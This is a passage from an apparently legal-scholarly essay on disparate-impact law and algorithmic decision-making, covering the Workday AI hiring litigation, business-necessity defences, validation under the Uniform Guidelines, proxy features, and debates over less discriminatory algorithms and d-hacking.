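The plaintiffs asked for the results of that testing and did not get them. In an order issued on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tested for bias.

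Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants. Workday's contracts allow it to produce the records under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday legal control of them, because Workday could not obtain them on demand. A year earlier, Lin had thought the company could probably gain access to the data it needed to notify applicants. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed third parties, some told them to ask Workday.

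She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring and the reports could show what it knew about disparities. These reports are a poor substitute for applicant records because the standard form, the EEO-1, counts a company's employees by job category, race and sex. It leaves out everyone the company rejected, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it.

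Even complete application records may not include the applicant's age. Lin suggested estimating it from graduation year, which would mean that the plaintiffs also relied on a proxy. Such estimates tend to understate a disparity. Suppose employers interview 20 per cent of older applicants and 30 per cent of an equal number of younger ones, and the estimate misclassifies a random tenth of each group. The measured rates would be 21 and 29 per cent, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 8. Some of the plaintiffs had also left clues to their age off their applications, so the estimate would miss people like them.

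The tools also changed during the lawsuit, when Workday bought another company, HiredScore, in 2024. Workday argued that people screened by HiredScore's tools should not be able to join the lawsuit. Judge Lin refused to exclude them for now, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).

These disputes support Kim and Eisler's claim that plaintiffs mainly lack data, but cast some doubt on the claim that the obstacle is informational and not legal. Kim and Eisler treat limits on discovery as a secondary problem, yet in this case the rules on privilege and control keep the information from the plaintiffs.

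Kim and Eisler propose three reforms. The first would let testers send fictitious applications to an algorithm and sue over the results, as courts have allowed in housing since 1982. This works well when software uses a protected trait directly. One woman applied to iTutorGroup twice with different birth dates and got an interview only when she claimed to be younger. The EEOC later obtained a $365,000 settlement from the company, whose software automatically rejected older applicants. But testers would learn nothing about the lender's model from a pair of applications that differ only in race. To detect a learned proxy, they would need many realistic profiles that reproduce how addresses, savings and work histories differ between groups.

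The second would require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report outcomes by protected group, and the third would let regulators obtain aggregate results but not source code. Either could supply the missing selection rates, but to help prove causation, the data would have to cover each stage separately, because a final hiring rate combines the tool's effect with the recruiter's.

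### The dispute over certification

The plaintiffs now want to bring class actions for discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability, which makes the Wal-Mart test directly relevant. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two companies built the three tools at issue, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. If so, "Workday's AI" may be too broad to count as one practice. The plaintiffs could answer part of this objection by proposing a separate class for each tool.

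Workday also argues that recruiters make the decisions, so any claim has to go job by job. Taking jobs into account is statistically sound, because pooled figures can show an age gap even when age makes no difference within any job. Suppose half of the applicants for one job get interviews and a tenth of the applicants for another do, regardless of age. If 800 of 1,000 younger people apply for the first job and the rest for the second, while 800 of 1,000 older people apply for the second and the rest for the first, 42 per cent of the younger group and 18 per cent of the older group get interviews. Pooling can also hide discrimination. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research finding that a hiring tool can pass an aggregate bias audit and still systematically screen people out by race. But an expert can compare older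 and younger applicants within each job and then combine the results, so differences between jobs do not require thousands of separate trials.

The evidence on causation looks more limited. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's claims that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail at either group of employers. If employers rejected 95 per cent of older applicants without the tools and 97 per cent with them, nearly all older applicants would report the same experience, even though the tools had cut their chances by two-fifths.

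No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

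## Business necessity when the defence is accurate prediction

Once a plaintiff has shown that a model causes a disparity, the defendant has to justify using it. The mortgage lender would rely on the model's results on held-out data. Almost every company that uses a model has similar evidence, because companies don't pay for models that can't predict.

### What the defendant has to show

The wording of the defence depends on the kind of claim.

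| Claim | What excuses the practice |
|---|---|
| Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | It is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity |
| Employment: age | It rests on a reasonable factor other than age |
| Housing | It is necessary to achieve a valid interest |
| Credit, under the official commentary to Regulation B until July 2026 | It meets a legitimate business need that the creditor cannot reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means |

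Selmi regards the age standard as less rigorous than Title VII's and the housing standard as slightly vaguer. Title VII also requires the employer to connect the practice to a particular position. A lender need only connect its practice to a business interest, usually repayment, which a model can predict directly. But the credit wording helped applicants by making the lack of a less harmful alternative part of the defence.

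Courts disagree about what "necessity" requires. According to Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, some have asked for a "manifest relationship" between a trait and the job, and others for a significant correlation with performance. Under either reading, the employer must first show that what it predicts matters to the job. Suppose a company rejects a candidate because a Google search for her name brings up an advertisement suggesting she has a criminal record. If a criminal record is irrelevant to the job, the company can't defend the rejection by showing that the suggestion is accurate.

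### Albemarle and the Uniform Guidelines

Psychologists validate an employment test by gathering evidence that it measures something relevant to the job. The Supreme Court closely examined one validation study in Albemarle. The company used two general intelligence tests to choose workers for skilled jobs at its paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. Shortly before the trial, it hired a psychologist to validate the tests. Supervisors compared workers in pairs and picked the one who did the better job, and the psychologist compared their choices with the workers' test scores.

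Several of the correlations were statistically significant, as Selmi notes, but the Court rejected the study. The tests predicted the supervisors' choices in some groups of jobs and not in others. "Better" was so vague that each supervisor could have meant something different by it. The study also covered experienced white workers in jobs near the top of the mill's promotion ladders, but the company gave the tests to younger applicants, many of them Black, who would start much lower. A company that trains a hiring model on its current employees' appraisals could easily repeat all these mistakes.

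Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), an employer that uses a model to screen applicants for a call centre can rely on three kinds of validity.

Criterion validity requires data showing that the scores predict important elements of job performance. The employer analyses the job, chooses a measure such as calls resolved per day, and checks whether people with higher scores do better on it. The people studied should resemble those who normally apply. Supervisors' ratings must not take the scores into account, or the ratings will agree with the model because they were based on its scores. The Guidelines also caution against calculating the best weights for a test and judging the test on the same sample, which exaggerates its validity. Data scientists test models on held-out data to avoid the same problem.

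An employer can use some measures, including error rates, absenteeism and length of service, without a full job analysis if it shows that they matter to its business. It therefore has a strong initial case for using a model that predicts how long people will stay, like the one Xerox used. Selmi thinks an employer with high turnover might even be able to justify using commuting distance, the feature Xerox withheld from its model.

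Content validity means the test is a representative sample of the work. A simulated call with an angry customer could qualify, but a model that scores résumés could not. The Guidelines also rule out content validity as a defence for tests presented as measuring traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership.

Construct validity applies to tests of traits such as patience. If the model rated applicants' patience from video interviews, the employer would have to show that the scores measure patience and that patience matters to important parts of the job. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations describe this as an "extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies. Most employers with a model will prefer criterion validity because they already have the model's training data.

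The Guidelines do not apply to age or disability claims, so they would not govern the age case against Workday.

### Is prediction enough?

Barocas and Selbst identified the central problem in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which is that case law and the Guidelines let an employer justify a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find correlations that predict it. In their testimony, they divided discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". The law can in theory deal with the first group, because a faulty model is hard to defend. Employers can probably validate models in the second group, which predict accurately because the qualities employers want are unevenly distributed in the world.

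Large datasets make validation easier still. Under the Guidelines, a test generally counts as related to performance if the correlation between the two is significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance would produce a correlation that strong no more than one time in twenty. With *n* people, a correlation passes once it exceeds roughly 1.96/√*n*, which is about 0.20 for 100 employees and about 0.02 for 10,000. A correlation of 0.02 accounts for only 0.04 per cent of the variation in performance.

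The EEOC and its partner agencies partly foresaw this problem. They set no minimum correlation, but promised to closely review any test with a low correlation, a large sample and a large adverse impact. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes replacing significance tests with a flexible test of reasonableness, and judging validity by whether a procedure is based on the essential functions of the job.

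Selmi thinks Barocas and Selbst underestimate the courts. Most employment tests correlate with job performance at about 0.3, and judges have scrutinized such figures. One appeals court sent a case against Gulf Oil back for further consideration even though the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Another upheld an Atlanta test for lieutenants that had a correlation of 0.33, but only after a lengthy analysis. In Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977), the Supreme Court rejected Alabama's minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards because the state had not shown how much strength the job required.

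Selmi also relies on a case about Philadelphia's transit police. Applicants had to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The transit authority argued that faster officers were always better. In 1999 an appeals court applied one of the strictest versions of the defence, ruling that the cut-off had to measure the minimum the job required. The authority still won in 2002, with evidence that people who passed the run were much more likely to be able to do the work.

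According to Selmi, no court has agreed to trust a model that the company cannot explain. The company has the burden of proof, and a plaintiff who cannot examine the model cannot propose an alternative to it. Yet Selmi concedes that a significant correlation with a valid measure of performance will probably satisfy Title VII if the employer can also say what distinguishes the people it selects. A lender might likewise succeed by showing that applicants with more Facebook friends repay more reliably.

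Selmi is closer to Barocas and Selbst than he first appears, because all three would expect a company to be able to defend an explainable model that accurately predicts a legitimate outcome. A plaintiff may therefore do better to question what the accuracy figures measure. However, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) would also require the company to show that it had searched for alternatives.

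### Predicting the wrong thing

An employer has to turn "good employee" into something a computer can count. Barocas and Selbst point out that employers can usually do this in several reasonable ways, some of which will harm a protected group more than others. The call centre wants people who solve customers' problems, but its records may contain only supervisors' ratings.

Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female workers, and in each group 50 are capable and 50 are weak at the job. Supervisors give a good rating to 45 of the capable men and 35 of the weak ones, but to only 15 of the capable women and 5 of the weak ones. The ratings contain a little information about ability and a lot of bias.

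The company trains a model to predict these ratings from old résumés. The résumés reveal nothing about ability, but their hobbies and wording allow the model to tell men from women nine times out of ten. It recommends 90 of the men and 10 of the women. If its mistakes about sex are unrelated to ability or ratings, the results look like this:

| | Recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 | 10 |
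| Women | 10 | 90 |
| Rated good by supervisors | 74 | 26 |
| Actually good at the job | 50 | 50 |

The model predicts the rating correctly for 148 of the 200 employees, or 74 per cent, and its recommendations correlate with the ratings at 0.48, well above the usual 0.3 for an employment test. But the model identifies capable employees no better than chance. Testing it on held-out data would not reveal this, because the same supervisors rated those employees too.

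Albemarle and the Guidelines give the plaintiff a good argument here. The EEOC expects employers to consider whether ratings are biased, especially when they differ significantly between groups. To prove the bias, the plaintiff would still need another measure of performance, such as the number of calls each employee resolved.

That measure can be biased as well, for instance if supervisors send the most difficult callers to women. Bazemore v. Friday (1986) involved a similar problem among North Carolina officials who advised farmers. Those who worked on tobacco earned more, and nearly all of them were white. Selmi argues that the crop could not neutrally explain the pay gap if race had determined who was assigned to tobacco.

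This argument is weaker against lenders. Repayment is close to what they want, and recording a missed payment involves less judgment than a supervisor's rating. The argument still applies if the lender's staff decided which late payments to record, or if the model predicts something less closely tied to repayment, such as whether a loan officer would have approved the applicant.

### Outcomes for people who were turned away

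The lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Held-out data come from the same pool of borrowers and have the same gap, so high accuracy may be weak evidence of how well the model predicts for the rejected applicants who are now suing.

Selmi compares this to a law school that finds a correlation between its students' admission test scores and their first-year grades. Unless the school has admitted people with a wide range of scores, it does not know that applicants with lower scores would have done worse.

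Missing outcomes can sometimes help the group that faced discrimination. Selmi cites an argument by the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth about a biased manager who hires Black applicants only if they seem exceptionally good. The Black employees in the company's records will then be unusually productive, and a model trained on productivity may favour applicants like them. The more biased the manager was, the stronger this effect. But the effect depends on the company measuring productivity fairly. If the model learns to predict the manager's decisions instead, as the St George's admissions program did, it will copy the bias.

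The Guidelines let an employer study its current employees and expressly do not require it to hire anyone just to make a validity study possible. Selmi's claim that the law has always required evidence about whether rejected applicants would also have done well is therefore too strong as a description of the Guidelines. A court that followed Albemarle could still reject a study of the wrong people. The lender could strengthen its case by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off and seeing how many repaid. This would lead to some extra defaults, but it would produce the evidence that its existing records lack.

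### Accuracy for each group

Suppose a model predicts correctly for 90 per cent of 900 white applicants and 60 per cent of 100 Black applicants. It is right for 870 of the 1,000 applicants, so the company can truthfully report 87 per cent accuracy. That figure hides the model's poor results for Black applicants because there are so few of them.

Different things can predict success in different groups. Barocas and Selbst describe a company with many successful young employees and a few successful older ones with different credentials and backgrounds. A model trained on all of them will mostly learn what distinguishes the young ones. The company could collect more detailed information about older applicants but may decide that this costs too much.

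Under the Guidelines, a procedure may be unfair if one group scores lower than another but does not perform correspondingly worse in the job. When a procedure has an adverse impact and the employer has enough employees in each group, the EEOC expects the employer to investigate whether this is happening. The duty falls mainly on large employers and test developers, and small employers are generally exempt. A vendor that supplies hundreds of employers would struggle to claim that it had too little data.

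A difference in accuracy does not by itself show which group is worse off. If most of the 40 mistakes about Black applicants were rejections of people who would have repaid, the model harmed those applicants, but if most were approvals of people who later defaulted, it was too lenient in granting loans. The plaintiff therefore needs separate counts of the two kinds of error. Wrongful rejections are harder to count because lenders observe repayment only for applicants they approve, a problem known as selective labels.

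If the employer finds unfairness, the Guidelines let it revise or replace the procedure. But it cannot give each race its own weights, since that would probably be disparate treatment.

### The housing department's 2019 proposal

In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Fair Housing Act, proposed a rule that would have shielded many models from this scrutiny. Under the text quoted in Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, a defendant could have defeated a claim at the outset by disclosing the main factors in its model and showing that they did not rely in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected trait. The defendant would also have had to show that the model predicted credit risk or a similar valid objective. Xiang calls this second condition trivial because the proposal set no minimum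 accuracy.

The first condition misses proxies that a model assembles from many weak clues. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are Black and half are white, and its model has 101 yes-or-no features. Each feature is true of 60 per cent of Black applicants and 40 per cent of white applicants, and the features are otherwise unrelated. A guess at an applicant's race from a single feature would be right 60 per cent of the time, so no feature is a close proxy. But a guess based on all 101, Black if most are true and white otherwise, would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Real features overlap, so combining them helps less, but in Tan and colleagues' résumés the clues to an applicant's sex added up in a similar way.

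The proposal relied on fairness through unawareness, which, as Xiang writes, computer scientists widely consider naive. Such a rule would have given lenders a clear reason to drop postcodes, but it would also have protected a lender whose model had learned to use other variables in their place.

The department left the provision out of its final rule in September 2020, saying it was premature to address algorithms more directly. It kept a broader defence for any practice intended to predict an outcome. The defendant had to show that the prediction served a valid interest and that the predicted outcome had no disparate impact on the protected group compared with similarly situated people outside it. The plaintiff could still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that achieved the same result without materially greater costs or burdens.

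This wording would have covered most algorithms, though it did not mention them. A lender might have relied on figures showing that its Black and white borrowers defaulted at similar rates, even though those figures would have left out every applicant it had rejected. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule in October 2020, just before it was due to take effect.

### Can a pure proxy be necessary?

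A pure proxy can pass every test of accuracy. In the lender's 200 records, district had no effect of its own on repayment. Yet 18 per cent of borrowers would have defaulted if the lender had approved everyone, compared with 12 per cent if it had rejected everyone inside the districts. Using district would have saved the lender money even though it had the right target, accurate records and the outcomes of all 200 loans.

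On these figures, the lender can argue that avoiding defaults is a legitimate business need and that using district helps to meet it. It can add that district is an indirect measure of family savings, which affect repayment.

But borrowers of the same race repaid at the same rate inside and outside the districts, so all of the benefit of using district comes from sorting people by race. Using race openly would work better. If the lender approved only the 120 white borrowers, 10 per cent would default. After Manhart, the law clearly forbids that, however accurate it is. It would be odd to call a less accurate version of the same sorting a business necessity.

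In Dothard, the Supreme Court said that if Alabama needed strong guards, it could test their strength directly. The lender could similarly ask applicants about their savings.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, an essay written as a fictional court opinion, responds to Barocas and Selbst's problem by requiring an employer to show that its model's scores both correlate with job performance and explain it. A pure proxy would fail that test. However, Title VII does not expressly require such an explanation, and a judge who thought criterion validity was enough could accept such a proxy. The better reading is that a feature useful only as a proxy for race has no "manifest relationship" to a job or a loan, even if it predicts accurately.

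Mixed proxies are harder to assess, and Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide when a feature is relevant enough to justify its correlation with a protected trait. For the flood-prone districts, the lender could claim business necessity only for the part of the model's weight that is due to flooding.

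## What counts as a less discriminatory alternative and who must look for it

Even if the mortgage lender justifies its model, a rejected applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, usually called a less discriminatory algorithm when it is another model. In employment cases, Title VII also requires showing that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative. This condition is easy to understand when someone suggests a different written test and the company turns it down. With a model, the alternative may not exist until the plaintiff's expert trains it, years after the company rejected the plaintiff.

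### Refusing an alternative nobody knew about

On the narrowest reading, an employer can refuse an alternative only if it knew about it. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* would let plaintiffs win at this step only if the employer had "actually considered and rejected" the alternative. Black and colleagues explain that the article bases this rule on fairness to employers. No method guarantees finding the least discriminatory of all equally accurate models, so an employer could do its best and still lose the case because of a model it had missed.

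Under this reading, ignorance is a defence, because a company that compared its candidate models only on accuracy would never have considered and rejected a less discriminatory one. Companies would therefore be safer not measuring disparity at all. In 2023 the EEOC warned employers that they might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm they had considered during development, but this leaves open whether a company that never looked for one would be liable.

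The refusal could also take place during the lawsuit, if the plaintiff presents a better model and the employer keeps using the old one. The present tense of "refuses" fits this reading, and *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* accepts that a court could order the employer to change its model from then on. But an employer that switched at once would not have refused, and the plaintiff might get nothing for past rejections. Black and colleagues argue that an order about future decisions should at least entitle plaintiffs to recover their lawyers' fees, since few could otherwise afford to search for a model the employer had overlooked.

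This problem arises mainly in employment law. Under the housing department's 2013 rule, the test is whether another practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve the defendant's interest, and the rule does not mention refusal.

### How good the alternative must be

Courts want evidence that an alternative would reduce the disparity. In Johnson v. City of Memphis (2014), a federal appeals court rejected a proposal to use simulations in a promotion test because the plaintiffs had no data showing that simulations were equally valid and less discriminatory. Such evidence is easier to produce for models because an expert can run two models on the same applicants.

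The law is less clear about how well the alternative must serve the business. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that cost and other burdens help determine whether an alternative would be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice. Only three other justices joined that part of her opinion, so it did not bind lower courts. A majority adopted her standard in Wards Cove, but the 1991 Act required courts to apply the law as it stood the day before that decision.

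Black and colleagues infer that Congress rejected the requirement that an alternative be equally effective, so a comparable one should be enough. That is plausible, but Congress did not replace the requirement with another standard, and employers can point out that O'Connor wrote her opinion before the cut-off date. Appeals courts have since variously required alternatives to be "equally effective", of "substantially equal validity" or "comparably as effective".

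The housing department has changed its position twice. In 2013 it declined to require that an alternative be equally effective, partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify. Its 2020 rule, which was blocked, required alternatives to be equally effective without materially greater costs. In 2023 the department restored the 2013 rule, explaining that equal effectiveness was not a requirement under the Supreme Court's Inclusive Communities decision. The department's original reason is weaker for models, because companies routinely measure how well they perform.

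Suppose the lender's current model approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants, and 39 of the 780 borrowers default. Another model would approve 580 white applicants and 200 Black applicants, and 41 of the 780 borrowers would default. The gap in approval rates falls from 15 percentage points to 8, while the default rate rises from 5.0 to 5.3 per cent. The lender could reject this model under the 2020 rule because its default rate is slightly higher, but the applicant would have a good chance of winning under the 2013 rule.

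The lender's own figures may be too uncertain to show which model is better. With 780 loans and a default rate of 5 per cent, chance alone would typically move the number of defaults by about six, so a difference of two defaults is little evidence that one model is better. An independent monitor reviewing the model of Upstart, an online lender, treated an alternative as comparable if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's performance. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty by using the existing model.

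Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and the two sides reached an impasse. The company's objection had merit, because a loss too small to detect in one sample can still cost money over many thousands of loans. A lender with few records might also have such uncertain estimates of performance that it would have to accept a much worse model. But if a company may insist on practically identical performance, it will rarely have to adopt a less discriminatory model. Black and colleagues, two of whom advised a civil rights group involved in the review, would require the company to justify the tolerance it chooses. They would also require it to justify its measure of performance, because a company that measured success only by net revenue could find a reason to reject almost any model.

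A model that predicts equally well may still cost more to run, for instance if it needs more information about each applicant. A federal appeals court held in Robinson v. Lorillard Corp. (1971) that employers may have to bear some extra administrative costs, and that the expense of changing an unlawful practice does not justify keeping it. The EEOC decided the same year that employers should bear more expense when the impact is larger. In 2015 and 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further in settlements with the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which had let car dealers add to customers' interest rates. It named three alternative policies that would all have reduced the lenders' interest revenue. However, settlements are weak precedents, and other courts have rejected alternatives because they were expensive.

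### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues start from model multiplicity, which means that many models can perform equally well but make different decisions about individuals. They infer that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists. If so, it makes little sense to argue at trial over whether one exists. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, proposes that courts instead ask what reasonable steps the company took to find one.

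The company is in the best position to look for a less discriminatory alternative because it controls the training. Its developers already train many candidate models and compare their accuracy, and they could compare disparities at the same time. A plaintiff would need the model, the training data, records of the developers' choices, an expert and a lot of computing time. The plaintiffs suing Workday have not been able to get its customers' applicant records from it.

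Searching after a complaint is also slow. Even with the company's cooperation, the Upstart monitor took almost two years to find alternatives, and by then Upstart had replaced the model they were meant to improve on. An earlier search by Upstart might have spared some borrowers the disparity.

The proposal rests on a line of cases that made alternatives part of the employer's defence. In Lorillard, the court held that a practice is a business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would serve the purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts followed. In Albemarle, the Supreme Court remarked that plaintiffs could win by showing an alternative, but it did not need to decide the point and did not overrule Lorillard. Black and colleagues conclude that alternatives can matter both to the employer's defence and to the plaintiff's reply.

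Some later authorities support them. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 expect an employer that validates a test to investigate suitable alternatives and to make "a reasonable effort to become aware of" them. In Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska (1993), an appeals court considered a ban on beards for delivery drivers that excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The court required the employer to prove that it had no effective alternative, and the employer failed because it could easily have made a medical exception. The same court took a similar view in EEOC v. Dial Corp. (2006). In a housing case, Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo (1977), another appeals court held that the defendant must first show that no less discriminatory course was available. The plaintiff may then try to identify one.

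Under the proposal, the lender would have to prove both that its model met a business need and that it had made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. It would need to collect or estimate data on race and sex, test for disparities before and during use, have procedures for finding and adopting better models, and record why it stopped searching. Even if the search was reasonable, the applicant could still win by finding a model the lender had missed.

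Which steps are reasonable would depend on the size of the disparity, the cost of each step and what research has shown to work. Companies should at least make changes that pay for themselves, such as collecting information that improves accuracy enough to cover its cost. They should not be able to defend an avoidable disparity by saying they have already paid for the model.

### Objections to the duty

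The text of Title VII is the hardest obstacle to making employers rule out alternatives as part of their defence. Since 1991 the Act has expressly required the plaintiff to demonstrate the alternative, and this third step might seem to have no purpose if employers had already ruled alternatives out. Black and colleagues answer that a practice can hardly be "necessary" when a modest search would have found an equally good one with less disparity. The third step would still cover alternatives that a reasonable search had missed, including ones that do not involve a model.

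That answer is coherent, but little case law supports it. Lorillard is older than both Albemarle and the 1991 Act, and Pizzaco and Dial come from a single appeals court. The Guidelines are better support because they already provide for a reasonable effort, though they cover only some employment claims. The housing department expressly gave the burden to plaintiffs in 2013 so that neither side would have to prove a negative. In credit, the commentary to Regulation B included alternatives in its description of the lender's defence, but Black and colleagues think its references to Title VII implied that the plaintiff had the burden. When they wrote in 2024, no court had decided whether companies have a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms.

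Companies also worry that the search would never end. A developer can always try another set of features or another way of training, and Black and colleagues concede that finding the least discriminatory model is often impossible. They ask only for a reasonable search, though it may be difficult to say when such a search can stop. FairPlay, a firm that tests lenders' models, found no suitable alternatives in 100 searches but found some in 300. A lender that stopped after 100 could carefully document that it had found nothing, and a court would need evidence about industry practice to decide whether it had stopped too soon.

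Cost is a weaker objection to the simpler steps. Adding a measure of disparity to software that already compares models is nearly free, and trying different subsets of the existing features is fairly cheap. New data can be expensive, and a small lender could not do everything that a large bank can. A review on Jotwell describes the choice as either accepting a given level of bias or spending somewhat more time, money and computing power to reduce it.

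A search could also give false reassurance. If the model predicts biased supervisors' ratings, every alternative that predicts them equally well has the same flaw. Black and colleagues would therefore still require the company to defend its target and its data. For example, they think the right response to tenant screening based on criminal, eviction and credit records may be to abandon the model.

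### Why measured performance is not enough

Once someone has found an alternative, a court has to compare it with the company's model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that measuring accuracy and disparity for both models and seeing which does better would let almost any plaintiff win.

The court would probably measure accuracy and disparity on data from different times. Measuring accuracy requires known outcomes, and new borrowers may take years to repay or default, so the court would use the lender's records from before the model was deployed. The selective labels problem still applies to rejected applicants. Measuring disparity requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, so the court could use data on people who applied after deployment.

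Proposition 1 in the paper states that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule has perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another. The proof is to write such a rule:

1. If the applicant appears in the old records, approve those who repaid and reject those who defaulted.
2. If the applicant appears in the new records, approve everyone.

The rule makes no mistakes on the old records and approves 100 per cent of every group in the new ones. A version that approved the same smaller share of each group would look less absurd. Either version has only memorised the old answers and can't help predict who will repay.

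No court would force a lender to use this rule, but a ban on memorising would be hard to apply because ordinary models also memorise. A nearest-neighbour model gives each applicant the outcome of the most similar person in its records. When the lender tests the model on those same records, each applicant's closest match is their own record, so the model is always right. A large enough neural network can also fit its training data perfectly. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no definition based only on measured performance can separate these models from useful ones.

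Developers deal with this problem by testing models on held-out data. In court there may be no held-out data left, because the plaintiff's expert can examine all the available records before choosing an alternative. A neutral expert could withhold some records, which would help measure disparity, but those records would still lack outcomes for rejected applicants.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a court can reasonably expect it to perform on new people. The alternative must be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original model and to have a significantly lower disparity. Black and colleagues' definition allows the alternative to be slightly less accurate.

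The projection is fairly simple when both models are of the same type, such as two decision trees of similar size. The court can compare their results on representative data, because it has no other reason to expect one to perform better than the other on new data. If the lender uses a logistic regression and the applicant offers a complex neural network, better results on existing records are less convincing, since the network has more freedom to fit chance patterns in the data. The court would have to consider the number and complexity of the records. Laufer and colleagues offer no formula for this, so reasonable experts could still disagree.

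### D-hacking

Companies can also choose a model whose low disparity may not last beyond the sample used to test it. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. In d-hacking, someone looks through many models and picks one whose disparity happens to be low in a particular sample, either as a deliberate trick or by honest mistake.

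They trained four common types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software designed to reduce the disparity between men and women. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times. The table gives each type's average disparity, then its disparity on the split where logistic regression did best.

| Model type | Average over ten splits | One favourable split |
|---|---|---|
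| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression had by far the largest disparity on average, but it looked the fairest of the four models on the favourable split. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since every model scored between 91 and 94 per cent on that split. In a second dataset, on German borrowers, the disparity for logistic regression averaged 9.2 points but was 0.8 on its best split.

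The ranking can also change when models are applied to a new population. The researchers trained and tested models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The random forest had the smallest disparity in Suffolk County, at 1.0 point, but its disparity rose to 5.9 points in the rural area. The support vector machine had the smallest disparity there, at 2.7 points. The disparity for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6.

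These results complicate the duty to search, because the more models a company tries, the more likely one is to look good by luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true disparity of 10 points, and the lender tests them on samples of 1,000 white and 400 Black applicants. Chance typically moves the measured disparity by about 3 points in either direction. If the errors were independent, the best-looking model would show a disparity of only about 3 points. Models tested on the same people make related errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the lender would still overstate its improvement. It should check the chosen model on records not used to choose it.

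Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that companies document every analysis, register their fairness tests in advance and try their models on hypothetical populations. They point out that courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not due to chance, and argue that a company that claims its model is fair should meet a comparable standard.

### Hindsight

A plaintiff can d-hack in a way the company could not, by choosing an alternative model after seeing data from deployment. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a company develops two models that look equally accurate and equally discriminatory in its data, and picks one arbitrarily. After deployment, new data suggest that the other model would have produced less disparity. The plaintiff can now present that model as the alternative, although the company had no way to know which would produce less disparity. With hundreds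 of such models to choose from, a plaintiff could nearly always find one that looks better in retrospect.

Whether the court should use the new data depends on what it is trying to achieve.

| Aim | Data for the comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the company did wrong | Only what it had before deployment | The company was not at fault |
| Prevent future discrimination | Everything now available | The company should switch |
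| Deter companies from using discriminatory models | Only what it had before deployment | The company could have tested in advance and found no difference |

Using only the earlier data lets companies run the test before anyone sues, which suits Black and colleagues' duty to search. But it could also reward a company for having poor data. A lender with very few records on Black applicants might be unable to tell a good model from a bad one, and so might never appear to be at fault. Laufer and colleagues would still let plaintiffs challenge such data as unrepresentative, and evidence from after deployment could help them do so.

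It would be strange to ignore the newer data when choosing a model for future decisions. The difference between the two models could still be due to chance in who applied that year, but without other evidence, the model that has shown less disparity so far is the better choice. Laufer and colleagues do not resolve the conflict between judging the company on what it knew and improving its future decisions.

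The words "refuses to adopt" leave room to treat the two questions separately. An employer that keeps its old model after seeing good evidence for a better one is refusing the better model from then on, whatever it knew before. For applicants it had already turned away, it is fairer to ask whether a reasonable search of its earlier data would have found the better model.

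## Why equally accurate models can differ in their disparities

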